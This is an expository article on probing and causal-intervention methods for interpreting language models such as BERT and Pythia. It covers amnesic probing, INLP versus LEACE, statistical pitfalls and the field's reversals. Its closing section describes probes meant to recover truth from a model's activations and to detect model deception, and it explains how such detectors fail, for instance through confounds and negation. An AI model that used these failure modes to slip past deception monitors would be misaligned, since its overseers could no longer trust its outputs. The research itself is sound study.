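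Such heavy editing could harm BERT even if the property didn't matter, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. One removed the same number of random directions. The other restored the correct labels by attaching them to the edited vectors as extra numbers, then retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovered, the missing labels could account for the damage; otherwise, INLP had removed something else as well.

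The table shows how often BERT predicted the right word after they edited its last layer. Without edits it scored about 94 percent.

| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Words correct after erasure | After removing random directions | After restoring the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
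| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that dependency labels, parts of speech and names matter for BERT's word predictions. Phrase boundaries apparently don't, at least in the last layer. A probe could identify them with over 80 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for always giving the more common answer, but erasing this information from the model slightly improved its predictions.

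Elazar and colleagues also reported that probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from erasure. They compared only six properties, and with so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Across all six, the more directions INLP removed, the greater the damage, so the damage may partly reflect how much of the vector INLP destroyed. For this reason, they warned against ranking the properties by importance.

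The results in the table are also for words that BERT could see, so it could predict them mostly by copying. When the researchers repeated the experiment with hidden words, as in training, BERT's unedited accuracy was 57 to 58 percent. Erasing information about the starts and ends of phrases now lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. These differences are small, but they are evidence against the claim that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries. The hidden-word test was uninformative for dependency labels because INLP removed 820 directions, more than the vector has dimensions, and accuracy was 4.7 percent whether the removal was targeted or random.

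The best evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is the pattern of errors it made once that information was erased. Erasing the 12 coarse part-of-speech tags from its vectors cut its accuracy on hidden conjunctions from 78 percent to 4 and on determiners such as "the" from 82 to 17, but on nouns only from 43 to 34. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" in one sentence and "a" with "final" in another. General damage to the vectors wouldn't obviously produce this pattern, and removing random directions left accuracy on determiners unchanged.

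### The pipeline, layer by layer

Elazar and colleagues then erased properties at one layer at a time and let the remaining layers run normally. Their evidence against the pipeline account came from visible words, where erasing the 12 coarse tags reduced performance most at layer 11, by 41 points. Erasing names also reduced performance most at layer 11, which fits the pipeline account better.

When the words were hidden, parts of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, names at layer 4, and phrase boundaries in the middle layers. What BERT's layers appear to do therefore depends heavily on whether the word it has to predict is hidden.

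BERT's ability to recover erased information complicates both results. When the researchers erased parts of speech from visible words in any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. When they erased them in higher layers, the later probes lost 17 to 46 points. The later layers can apparently work out a visible word's part of speech again, so an early erasure may do little harm even if the early layers normally use the information. But with hidden words, the later layers recovered little after an erasure at layer 2. The method finds the layers where BERT can't replace what it has lost, which may not be the layers where it first uses the property.

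### Repeating the experiment with more precise erasure

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the main experiment for dependency labels and both sets of part-of-speech tags, comparing INLP with two methods that remove only one direction per label.

*Mean projection* takes the average vector $u_i$ of the words with label $i$ and the average $u_r$ of all the other words, and removes the direction

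$$w_i = u_i - u_r$$

Suppose singular nouns average (3, 1) and plural nouns average (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so the method removes the first number and keeps the second. After it does this for every label, all the groups have the same average. A linear probe trained in the usual way on those words can then do no better than one that ignores the vectors. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure) also removes everything a linear probe could use, while changing the vectors as little as possible.

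The table gives word-prediction accuracy on visible words. Figures in brackets show the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy without any edits was again 94.1 percent.

| Erased property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
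| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties. By the original study's rule, there was no evidence that BERT used either of them. For the 45 tags, this reversed the original result, partly because INLP happened to need 765 directions instead of the original 585. With mean projection or LEACE, erasing a property always did more damage than removing random directions, but much less than erasing it with INLP. The same was true for hidden words.

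The failed control is weaker evidence than it seems, because INLP's directions overlap. In the hidden-word version, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that removing 738 of them eliminated only 425 independent dimensions. Random directions hardly ever overlap in this way, so removing 738 of those eliminates about 738 dimensions. For visible words, INLP used 779 directions for dependency labels, and removing that many random directions would leave nothing of a 768-number vector. BERT presumably then gives the same common word every time, which would explain the score of 4.7 percent. Because the random control removed more dimensions than INLP did, the comparison couldn't show whether BERT used the labels.

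The re-run therefore supports the original conclusion that BERT's predictions depend on this information, but not the reported size of the effect. Erasing dependency labels lowered accuracy by 87 points in the original study and by 7 to 15 points with the more precise methods. The ranking also changed, with the 45 part-of-speech tags now mattering more than dependency labels. Restoring the dependency labels after erasing them brought accuracy to about 97 percent with the newer methods but 87 percent with INLP, which had evidently removed other information too.

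These results come from single runs. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also couldn't obtain the data for names and phrase boundaries, so nobody has repeated the finding that drew the most attention, that BERT can do without a property that a probe reads easily. INLP tends to remove too much, but this doesn't weaken that finding, because removing too much is more likely to produce false damage than to hide real damage.

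### When the probe learns the wrong direction

More precise erasure doesn't solve every problem. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a linear probe can rely on the wrong features even when the right ones would give it perfect accuracy. The proof covers probes that place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. If another feature correlates with the property in those examples, using both moves them further from the boundary, so the probe gives the other feature some weight even though this can't improve its accuracy.

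Erasing such a probe's direction can damage a model that never used the property. Suppose that a classifier predicts a person's profession from the sign of the first number in a vector, and that the second number encodes gender. A perfect gender probe would use the direction (0, 1), but this probe learns (0.6, 0.8) because profession and gender are correlated in the probe's training data. Projecting this direction out turns (1, 2) into (−0.32, 0.24), which changes the predicted profession. But (1, −2) becomes (1.6, −1.2), and its prediction stays the same. The attempt to erase gender has therefore made the classifier's predictions depend on gender, which they didn't before.

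Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They trained a RoBERTa classifier to recognise contradictions, using only data in which the presence of negation words such as "never" didn't vary, so relying on those words would not help it. They then used INLP to erase negation. The classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance at every nonzero level of correlation between negation and contradiction that they tried, but not when there was no correlation. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used negation.

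Comparing with random directions wouldn't reveal this error, because random directions rarely coincide with the features a task depends on. Mean projection can make the same error. If two properties are correlated, the average vectors for the classes of one will usually differ in the other too. Dependency labels and parts of speech overlap heavily, since nearly every word with the determiner relation is a determiner. Some of the 7 to 15 points that BERT lost when its dependency label information was removed may be due to lost information about parts of speech.

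### Relative clauses and grammatical number

Narrower experiments have given clearer answers, because grammar predicts exactly which outputs should change. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) used sentences such as "The skater the officers love is happy". Here "the officers love" is a relative clause, which describes the noun "skater". When the verb "is" is hidden, BERT may predict a verb that agrees with "officers" unless it represents the hidden word as coming after the clause.

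The researchers used INLP to find eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. Instead of erasing these directions, they changed what the vector expressed along them. If $h_N$ is the part of the vector outside the eight directions and $h_w$ is its part along direction $w$, the edited vector is

$$h^{+} = h_N + \alpha \sum_{w} s_w h_w$$

Each $s_w$ is 1 if that part already indicates "inside the clause" and −1 if it indicates "outside", so after the edit all eight parts indicate "inside". The researchers set $\alpha$, the strength of the edit, to 4. They trained the INLP probes only on past-tense sentences, where verbs such as "loved" have the same form in the singular and plural. This made it unlikely that the directions encoded grammatical number.

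When they edited BERT's representation in this way to mark the hidden verb as inside the clause, BERT gave the wrong verb form up to 14 percentage points more probability. Pushing the representation further toward "outside" lowered that probability by only 2 points, but there was little room for improvement. In sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the same edit lowered it by up to 16 points. The edits had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number or the sentence had no relative clause, and edits along random directions didn't produce the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on others, though less strongly.

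The edits worked only in the middle layers, 5 to 8 of 12, although probes could detect the clause boundaries accurately in every layer. Compared with the phrase-boundary result, this is better evidence that BERT can hold information in a layer without using it there. Ravfogel and colleagues still advised caution about negative results, because later nonlinear layers may transform the edited vector in ways that a linear method can't account for.

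In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues erased grammatical number from a model's representations and tested its subject-verb agreement. The effect depended on which word's representation they edited and in which layer.

| Layer of BERT | 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost after erasing number from the subject | 32 | 28 | 22 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
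| Points lost after erasing number from the hidden verb | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 |

Removing equally many random directions lowered accuracy by at most 1 point in any of these layers. BERT's accuracy apparently stops depending on the grammatical number encoded at the subject noun at about the layer where it starts depending on the number encoded at the verb's position. When the researchers blocked the verb's direct attention to its subject over a range of layers, accuracy fell by about 10 points at most. It fell by up to 40 points when they blocked every word's attention to the subject. Much of the information about number must therefore reach the verb through other words.

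Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. Erasing the verb directions from a noun didn't harm agreement, and neither did erasing the noun directions from a verb. Yet a single linear probe trained on both could predict number perfectly from either. Erasing the directions this shared probe had learned damaged agreement when applied to the subject but hardly affected it when applied to the verb. The probe had found a way to predict number from verbs that BERT doesn't rely on.

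Both studies used INLP, but Kumar's criticism affects them less than it affects the original amnesic probing results. The two studies changed at most 70 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and the damage appeared only where it was expected on grammatical grounds.

### Redundant information

An edit can also miss information that a model does use. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) explained this in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* with the example of a vector that contains the same syntactic information twice. The model uses only the first copy, but a probe can reach full accuracy by using only the second. An edit guided by that probe changes the second copy and leaves the model's output the same, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the model doesn't use syntax.

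BERT's vectors do contain such redundancy. The first half of a vector carried an estimated 2.2 nats of information about a word's depth in the parse tree (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The second half carried 2.6 nats and the whole vector only 2.7, so almost all the information about depth in one half was also in the other.

They solved this by switching off a random part of the vector at each step of the probe's training, so that the probe had to learn to use all the copies. They tested these *dropout probes* on a BERT trained to answer questions, with ambiguous inputs such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" A year earlier, three of the same researchers had found no sign that this kind of model used syntax. With dropout probes, editing the vectors towards one parse or the other changed the model's answers in the expected direction. On another set of questions, about which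 of two nouns a clause described, edits towards the correct parse made the answers more accurate.

Dropout made the probes worse at predicting parse trees but better at changing the model's output. The most accurate probe is therefore not necessarily the best for finding out what a model uses.

In two BERT models trained for natural language inference, Tucker and colleagues found that no edit changed the predictions by more than 1 percentage point. But these models had answered "follows" to every ambiguous test item before any edit, so the test may have been unable to show an effect. One of them also scored 99 percent on a separate set of 486 sentence pairs designed to catch models that ignore syntax, so it may have been using syntax in a form that even these probes missed.

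### Questions, clefts and other filler-gap sentences

More recent studies often skip the probe and search directly for a direction that changes the model's output. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) applies this approach to sentences in which a phrase appears away from its usual place. In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" is the *filler*, and there is a *gap* after "liked", where the object would normally be. A full stop can follow "liked" in that sentence, but "I know that the man liked" still needs an object, such as "him".

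Their method, *distributed alignment search*, runs the model on both sentences and exchanges their values along a single direction. If $b$ is the vector from the sentence without a filler, $s$ the vector from the sentence with one, and $a$ a direction of length 1, the edited vector is

$$b' = b + (s^\top a - b^\top a)\,a$$

Training adjusts $a$, but not the model's weights, until the exchange makes the model predict a full stop instead of "him". The method thus searches for a direction that affects the model's output, whereas a probe searches for one that predicts a label. But because training rewards any direction that produces the desired output, success on the training sentences alone would be weak evidence of a grammatical mechanism.

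A stronger test is whether a direction learned from some constructions works on others. Boguraev and colleagues compared seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses and clefts such as "It was the boy that the man liked". In Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, the directions also worked on constructions left out of their training. They had significantly less effect on subject-verb agreement and on control sentences that had no filler but where the next word was again either a full stop or "him". This suggests that each model uses a shared mechanism for these constructions, and that the directions do more than make a full stop more likely.

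The mechanism is only partly abstract. At most positions, the directions worked better when the fillers in the training and test sentences were both people ("who") or both things ("what"). They didn't seem to transfer between single-clause sentences and sentences with the filler and gap in different clauses. Transfer was also noticeably weaker for embedded questions and relative clauses than for the other constructions.

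Researchers have since extended the method beyond large English models. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) applies it to small models trained on an amount of text closer to what a child hears. It searches for the filler-gap feature at six positions in each of 12 layers. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares filler-gap sentences across languages including German, Dutch and French, and trains its interventions only on sentences the model already handles correctly. German and Dutch put the verb at the end of an embedded clause, so the study excludes them from comparisons at the verb.

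## 2022–2026: Explanations for the reversals

By 2022, critics had challenged most of the well-known claims that probes had found grammar or facts inside language models. Researchers have since disagreed about why so many needed correcting. Some blame missing comparisons or weak statistics, and others blame the structure of neural networks or the habits of the field. Still others doubt that much was overturned.

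### Missing comparisons

Belinkov argues that a probe's score, such as 87.8, means little without a lower bound, such as the score on an untrained network, and an upper bound, such as human accuracy or the score of a model trained directly for the task. The other checks in Belinkov's review depend on what the researcher is claiming. A researcher who claims that a property is easy to extract should measure the probe's complexity, and one who claims that the model uses the property should intervene on the model.

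Missing comparisons explain some of the early mistakes. Shi and colleagues compared their translation system with an autoencoder but not with an untrained network. Petroni and colleagues did not test whether a model knew a fact or guessed it from a name. In other cases, researchers made the comparison but ignored it in their conclusions, as when Hewitt and Manning sharply distinguished trained models from baselines in their abstract.

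The record only partly supports Belinkov's preference for relative claims. The relative claim that training makes grammar easier to extract has held up well, but rankings of layers, which are also relative, have not. ELMo's two layers swapped ranks when Hewitt and Liang measured selectivity instead of accuracy, and Niu and colleagues found little support for the supposed order of BERT's layers. Layer rankings probably held up worse because two layers differ in many ways, including how easily a probe can recognise the original words, while a trained network and an untrained copy differ only in their training.

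### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the problem as one of statistics. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the brain whose signal appeared to predict what the photographs showed, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If a researcher tests 1,000 spots that have no real signal and accepts any result that chance would produce 5 percent of the time, about 50 will pass.

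The paper repeats the demonstration on a BERT with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. It averages the word vectors in each sentence, finds the main directions in which these averages vary, and checks whether any of them correlate with whether the review is positive or negative. Some correlations are significant at the usual 5 percent threshold. A standard correction for multiple tests would rule these out, but it wouldn't help in the harder case, where a probe clearly beats guessing but would do just as well on a random network.

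For that case, the paper proposes a randomisation test. The researcher runs the same probe on the trained network and on $B$ copies with random weights, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network}}{B + 1}$$

If training made no difference, the trained network's score would be equally likely to have any rank among the $B + 1$ scores. With 20 random copies, its chance of coming first would be 1 in 21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one random copy matches it, $p$ rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result is no longer significant.

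The paper applies the test with 100 random copies. On sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. On parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, because much of it is already available from the word vectors and remains after they pass through random layers. The sentiment result also calls for caution, because the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers and a test on 1,000 sentences could have missed a real effect.

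A third experiment tested whether a small language model, Pythia-160m, represents where places are. A probe using only the model's word vectors explained about 45 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude. Adding layers with random weights reduced this to about 38 percent. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the end.

This test would have shown that the 0.3 points translation training added to Conneau's tense score meant little. But it wouldn't have detected the problem with ordinary test sentences that the Jabberwocky experiment exposed. Training teaches BERT what words mean, so a probe that links "dog" to "chased" by meaning would score higher on BERT than on any copy with random weights, without detecting any syntax. Sinha's models trained on shuffled text are a more useful comparison for that confound than models with random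 weights.

### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways an explanation of a network can fail. The table matches each with a case from the history of probing.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance or on small choices in the analysis | A repeat of amnesic probing removed more directions for the 45 part-of-speech tags, and the random control then did more damage than the real erasure |
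| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | Linear probes could not tell black discs from white ones in the Othello model |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | A probe read grammatical number from BERT's verbs in a form that BERT doesn't rely on |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The measurement is sound but answers a different question | Stanford's article took the recovery of parse trees as evidence that BERT used them to understand sentences |

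The paper regards non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems, but mismatch explains more of the prominent cases in probing between 2017 and 2022. Researchers measured whether a probe could predict a property, then wrote about what the model had learned or used. Likewise, they took correct answers on LAMA as evidence of stored facts. Better statistics alone would not have prevented either mistake.

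*Underspecification*, one of two sources of non-identifiability, means that the data don't determine which rule is right, as when the subject of every training sentence is also the noun just before the verb. The paper recommends limiting the kinds of explanation allowed, as researchers do when they insist on simple probes. Testing on sentences where the rules give different results is often more direct.

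*Overdetermination* means that a network has several routes to the same output, each sufficient on its own. In the paper's minimal example, a network receives an input $X$ that is 0 or 1. Two internal units, $A$ and $B$, copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher might propose that the network works through $A$ alone, through $B$ alone, or through both.

| Test | Actual output | Predicted if only A matters | Predicted if only B matters | Predicted if both matter |
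|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0, no change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1, no change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without interventions, all three explanations fit the data perfectly. Choosing the simplest doesn't help, because $A$ alone and $B$ alone are equally simple and both are wrong. Setting each unit separately is the only way to identify the right one.

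Erasing a unit can be misleading here. If $X$ is 1 and the researcher erases $A$, the output stays at 1 because $B$ still works, so $A$ looks irrelevant. This is another reason to be careful with negative results from amnesic probing, such as the one for phrase boundaries, since nobody knows in advance where a real network has such backups.

### False positives from causal methods

Interventions can also make a model appear to use something that it doesn't. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that exchanging part of a vector may switch on a route that is normally inactive. Suppose a vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for plural and −1 for singular, but the model ignores it. The second would change the model's choice of verb, but it is always 0 in ordinary text. Now take the singular vector (−1, 0) and the plural vector (1, 0) and exchange their values along the diagonal direction, as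 distributed alignment search might. The singular vector becomes

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The edit changes the verb by moving the second number from 0 to 1. It combines a number that the model ignores with one that otherwise never varies, so the diagonal only appears to be where the model stores grammatical number.

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe the argument over whether "illusion" is the right word for these effects. Wu and colleagues replied that they arise naturally from how a model arranges its vectors, and so can reveal something true about the model. The best protection against being misled is to predict where the edit should have no effect. Ravfogel's relative-clause edits had no significant effect in sentences without a relative clause, whereas an edit that simply switched the verb would probably have changed those sentences too.

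Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raised a more general doubt about causal studies. These studies often propose a simple algorithm, look for the part of the network that corresponds to each step, and check whether swapping that part changes the output as the algorithm predicts. Most look for these parts with linear methods. Sutter and colleagues proved that without the restriction to linear methods, and under fairly mild assumptions, one can match any network to any algorithm that solves the same task.

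They then showed that this can happen in practice. In their test, a story introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm records whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. When they used a small reversible neural network to find the part of the model that matched the algorithm, Pythia models with random weights followed the algorithm's predictions 100 percent of the time. The method also matched the algorithm to trained models too small to have learned the task, though less accurately. In the larger model they tracked during training, linear methods came close to a perfect match only once training was complete.

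Pimentel, who co-wrote that paper, had helped to make much the same objection to probes in 2020, that a powerful enough method can recover the input and do the remaining computation itself. As with probes, nobody has found a principled way to decide how powerful the method should be.

The proof shows that a perfect match exists, but not that a researcher could find it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The studies of relative clauses and filler-gap sentences also used linear edits, so the result does not directly undermine them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that researchers know of no case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. Linear methods are therefore a reasonable choice for now, although researchers have mostly searched with these methods, which are poorly suited to finding non-linear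 cases.

### Habits of the field

Other explanations concern how researchers chose what to test. Belinkov notes that a probe can test only for a property that someone has chosen in advance, which ties research to existing annotated data, often in English. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about newer work, where probes find only the concepts that researchers were already looking for. The Othello model is the clearest example, because the first team looked for black and white discs and missed that the model represented them as "mine" and "yours".

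*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 papers on syntax in transformers published up to July 2025, provides good evidence that the research was narrow. Of these papers, 69 percent tested only English. BERT alone supplied 30 percent of the results, and BERT and its variants together supplied 58 percent. Only 19 percent of the work used interventions.

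It is much harder to show that convenience caused the mistakes. A probe takes little compute to train, and the Penn Treebank was ready to use, so researchers could run many experiments without first deciding what result would count against their hypothesis. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Graichen and colleagues also found that probing studies of BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, and suggested that Belinkov's criticism had contributed. But researchers were moving to GPT-style models at the time, which could explain part of the fall.

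Vague language probably contributed to the reversals too. "Encodes" is as vague as the undefined terms that Belinkov collected, such as "quality" and "readability". Pimentel and colleagues used it to mean shared information, which even a random network can have, while many readers would take it to mean something the model had learned.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell blame the way later papers cited earlier ones. They quote one paper that credits models such as BERT with "great abilities to capture dependency between words and syntactic structures", citing Jawahar and colleagues, and another that cites Hewitt and Manning for "impressive degrees of syntactic structure". They say both of the cited papers were more reserved.

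Two quotations show that this happened but not how often. The second is also a weak example, because Hewitt and Manning's own abstract referred to "entire syntax trees", a stronger claim than the one in the paper citing it. Tenney, Das and Pavlick likewise put their boldest claim in their title and their warnings in the text. Some of the exaggeration therefore began in the original papers' titles and abstracts, the parts people are most likely to read.

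### Two research communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe offer a reason the same problems came back. One research community grew out of natural language processing starting around 2016 and had its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018. Another, mechanistic interpretability, began in computer vision. Chris Olah introduced that name in 2020 to distinguish the study of a network's internal workings from methods that highlight important pixels. This second community turned to language models in 2021 and attracted people worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Until mid-2023, it published mostly on blogs and forums. Its popular reading guides often started with work from 2021 or 2022, after much of the argument about probes had taken place.

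Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newer community then repeated old debates about correlation and causation, and about how powerful an interpretive tool should be. One example is the debate over sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers have recently called for causal tests of these features, like the one Giulianelli and colleagues ran on their probe in 2018. In 2025, Heap and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders find apparently meaningful features even in random transformers, similar to what Conneau and colleagues had found with untrained encoders.

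The differences in venues and reading lists are well documented. The evidence for duplicated work includes some clear parallels but also complaints on social media, such as Belinkov's 2023 objection that one paper ignored about five years of relevant research. How much the split slowed progress is a matter of opinion.

The split can't explain the original reversals, which mostly happened within the older community. Hewitt and Manning, who introduced the structural probe, each later did research questioning what probe scores mean.

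### Is "overturned" the right word?

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues take the harshest view in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024). They describe probing as a method that showed promise in countless papers "only to be debunked repeatedly". As evidence, they write that untrained models and randomised data show "an equally high correlation with linguistic properties".

The studies they cite don't support the word "equally". Zhang and Bowman's trained language model beat the untrained LSTM, by a wide margin when labels were scarce. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe did far better on real tags than on random ones. Only their MLP probe for dependency edges did about equally well on real and random labels.

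Graichen and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Of the 147 studies in their review that used probes, 85 percent reported recovering syntactic information, and they conclude that transformers encode a substantial amount of syntax, even allowing for publication bias. But this count relies on each study's own verdict, so it can't show whether those verdicts were justified. They also found that probes succeeded about equally often on every kind of grammatical phenomenon, while the models' own behaviour was clearly better on some than on others. They acknowledge that this makes probe success a poor guide to how well a model handles grammar.

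There is a good case that the reversals mostly overturned what researchers had inferred from their measurements, rather than the measurements themselves. Few of the original scores have turned out to be wrong, although researchers re-ran only some of the experiments. Zhong and colleagues reproduced BERT's score on LAMA, and Nanda and colleagues again found that linear probes did badly on black and white discs. The main exceptions are Belinkov's early score for the translation decoder, which nearly doubled on revision, and the effect sizes in amnesic probing, which shrank greatly with more precise erasure.

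The word "overturned" fits only some of these results. Nanda and colleagues overturned the claim that the Othello model's representation of the board is essentially non-linear by finding a linear one. Niu and colleagues called the claim about the order of BERT's layers inconclusive rather than false. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell argued that no probing study had rigorously tested whether BERT encodes syntax, so there was no established result to overturn. Sharkey and colleagues now recommend treating a probe's success only as a hypothesis about what a model uses, and testing that hypothesis by intervention.

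## 2022–2026: Probes for truth and deception

A language model can give a wrong answer even when its activations contain the right one. This may happen because its training rewarded answers that people liked, or taught it to imitate text that repeats common mistakes. From 2022, researchers trained probes to recover the right answer from the activations, and later to detect when a model was deceiving someone. They used much the same methods as the work on grammar and ran into several of the same problems.

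### Looking for truth without labels

Most probes learn from labelled examples, but people can't label the answers to questions they can't answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

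The method turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, $x^+$, which answers "Yes", and $x^-$, which answers "No". The researchers recorded a model's activations for both. They then subtracted the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and did the same for "No", to keep the probe from simply detecting the last word. A linear probe converted each result into a probability $p$ that the text was true. For each question, training reduced the loss

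$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

Suppose the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.2. The first term of the loss, which pushes the two probabilities towards adding up to 1, is 0.01. The second, which pushes the smaller one towards zero, is 0.04. Without the second term, a probe could reach a loss of zero by giving both answers a probability of 0.5 every time.

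Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews and common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the datasets. For the other five, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, where guessing would score 50 percent. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, averaged 67.2 percent, and a linear probe trained with labels averaged 83.7 percent.

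A more relevant test was whether CCS still worked when a model's output was wrong. The researchers put incorrectly answered questions before the real one, which lowered the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA from 80.4 percent to 70.9 percent. The accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 percent to 83.8 percent. A method that separates what a model has learned from what it outputs should hold up in this way, but the wrong answers did not lower the accuracy of most of the other models, so the evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

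The loss is also zero if the probe gets every answer exactly backwards. Burns and colleagues therefore scored both readings on each test set and kept the better one. More seriously, many properties besides truth also give zero loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this with a short construction in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Let $h(q)$ be any yes-or-no property of a question, coded as 1 or 0, such as whether it mentions an animal. A probe that sets $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$ makes both terms of the loss zero.

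The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it, but Farquhar and colleagues' experiments showed that both can happen. They added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of prompts about film reviews. With the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, CCS then did no better than chance at telling whether a review was positive, and on many training runs it identified the added word perfectly. Two simpler unsupervised methods also found the added word instead of the sentiment.

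In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, and the methods learned to predict that opinion. The prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copied, so her opinion may not have been a pure distraction. In a third experiment, the prompt described only her general outlook, but almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on texts where that outlook affected it. Those probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

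### Negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained their probes with labels, using 6,084 true and false statements about six subjects, including animals, cities and inventions (described in Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*). They trained small neural networks on five subjects and tested them on the sixth, to check that the networks had learned something more general than facts about one subject. Accuracy was fairly high.

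Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the percentage of scientific statements that probes at three layers of the model classified correctly.

| Layer (of 60) | Ordinary statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on the ordinary versions and on other negations |
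|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |

Scores well below 50 suggest that the probes had learned something that reverses under negation. Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $n$ be 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. A probe might detect

$$a = t \times n$$

which roughly records whether the sentence's words belong together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do. On ordinary statements $a$ and $t$ are identical, so the training data couldn't separate them. On negated statements they are opposites. A probe that relied on $a$ alone would get only about 18 percent of the negated statements right, so the actual scores suggest a mixture of $a$ and other cues.

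Marks and Tegmark, and later Bürger and colleagues, responded by training on ordinary and negated statements together. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), Bürger and colleagues mainly found that two directions, one for truth and one for whether a statement is negated, carry over well to new datasets. Training on both kinds of statement was an improvement, but it only protects against a confound that researchers already know about.

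### From truth to deception

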